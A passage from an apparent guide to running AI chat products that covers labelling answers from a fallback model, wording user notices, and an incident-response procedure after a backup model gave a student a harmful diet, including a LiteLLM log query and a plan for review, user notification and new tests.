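Yu's translation system is a good example of how to label backup output. If its language models fail, the system can use ordinary machine translation for the rest of a passage. The final message for that passage identifies the kind of backup, so the app can label the text and offer to compare it with the original or try again. Yu writes that "fallback provenance is part of correctness", meaning that a complete translation is still wrong in one respect if the reader doesn't know where it came from. The public version of the software passes 38 tests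 covering these labels and other features, but Yu does not test whether readers notice or understand the labels.

The label stays with the saved translation, which is useful for chat products too. A banner at the top of the screen disappears when the outage ends, but a student may reread an answer the night before an exam. The homework app should show a notice before the first backup answer and a small label on each one. The software should take the label from the serving-model record, because using the requested model could repeat Perplexity's mistake of displaying the wrong name.

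The notice should explain what has changed for the user, since a model's name means little to most people. The homework app could display: "Our usual tutor is unavailable. A backup can help with maths and grammar, but it makes more mistakes." For everything else, the notice should include another source of help, such as the crisis line. A second message should appear when the usual model returns.

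An untested fallback model is unacceptable even if a notice tells users about the switch. A 14-year-old who reads that the fallback model makes more mistakes can't tell which of its answers are dangerous. The notice lets users check important answers and report problems, but the tests and filters still have to prevent the harm.

### After a harmful answer

Suppose a parent reports that the homework app gave her daughter a starvation diet, and the record shows that the small model wrote it. The company should take the following steps.

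1. **Stop the fallback.** In LiteLLM, the "disable_fallbacks" setting works on a single request or a whole access key, and the app then receives the primary model's own error. The app should show the outage notice in response. The team should send a test request to confirm that the small model no longer answers, because a spending limit or the app's own code may still lead to it. It should also save the logs before any automatic deletion.

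2. **Find every affected answer.** The serving model is a better search term than the time of the outage, because some switches happen outside outages. This query returns the LiteLLM log entries for requests that fell back, and for those with no value on record:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM "LiteLLM_SpendLogs"
WHERE metadata->>'attempted_fallbacks'
      IS DISTINCT FROM '0';
```

The team should also search the saved deployment names for switches within a group. It should check the large model's later answers in the same conversations, since that model may have continued the diet plan.

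3. **Recheck the answers.** Suppose the small model gave 20,000 answers, of which 25 were harmful. The judge from the earlier example would flag about 220, of which about 200 would be safe. People can read all of these in a day. The judge would still miss two or three harmful answers, so people should also read every answer about food, self-harm or medicine.

4. **Notify the users.** The company should contact anyone in immediate danger as soon as it finds the answer, without waiting for the full review. If the pharmacy's assistant had told a customer to take two more sleeping tablets, a pharmacist should phone her. Each message should quote the harmful answer, correct it and explain where to get help. For a student, the company also needs to decide whether to contact a parent or the school, since telling a parent could put some students at risk. Users whose answers the team could not check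 should hear that as well.

5. **Add the failures to the test set.** The team should remove personal details, write several variations of each prompt and include the earlier turns if they contributed to the answer. The fallback model should have to pass these tests and the full drill before the company turns it back on. The new prompts should stay out of the test that compares the two models, since they would bias it against the small one.
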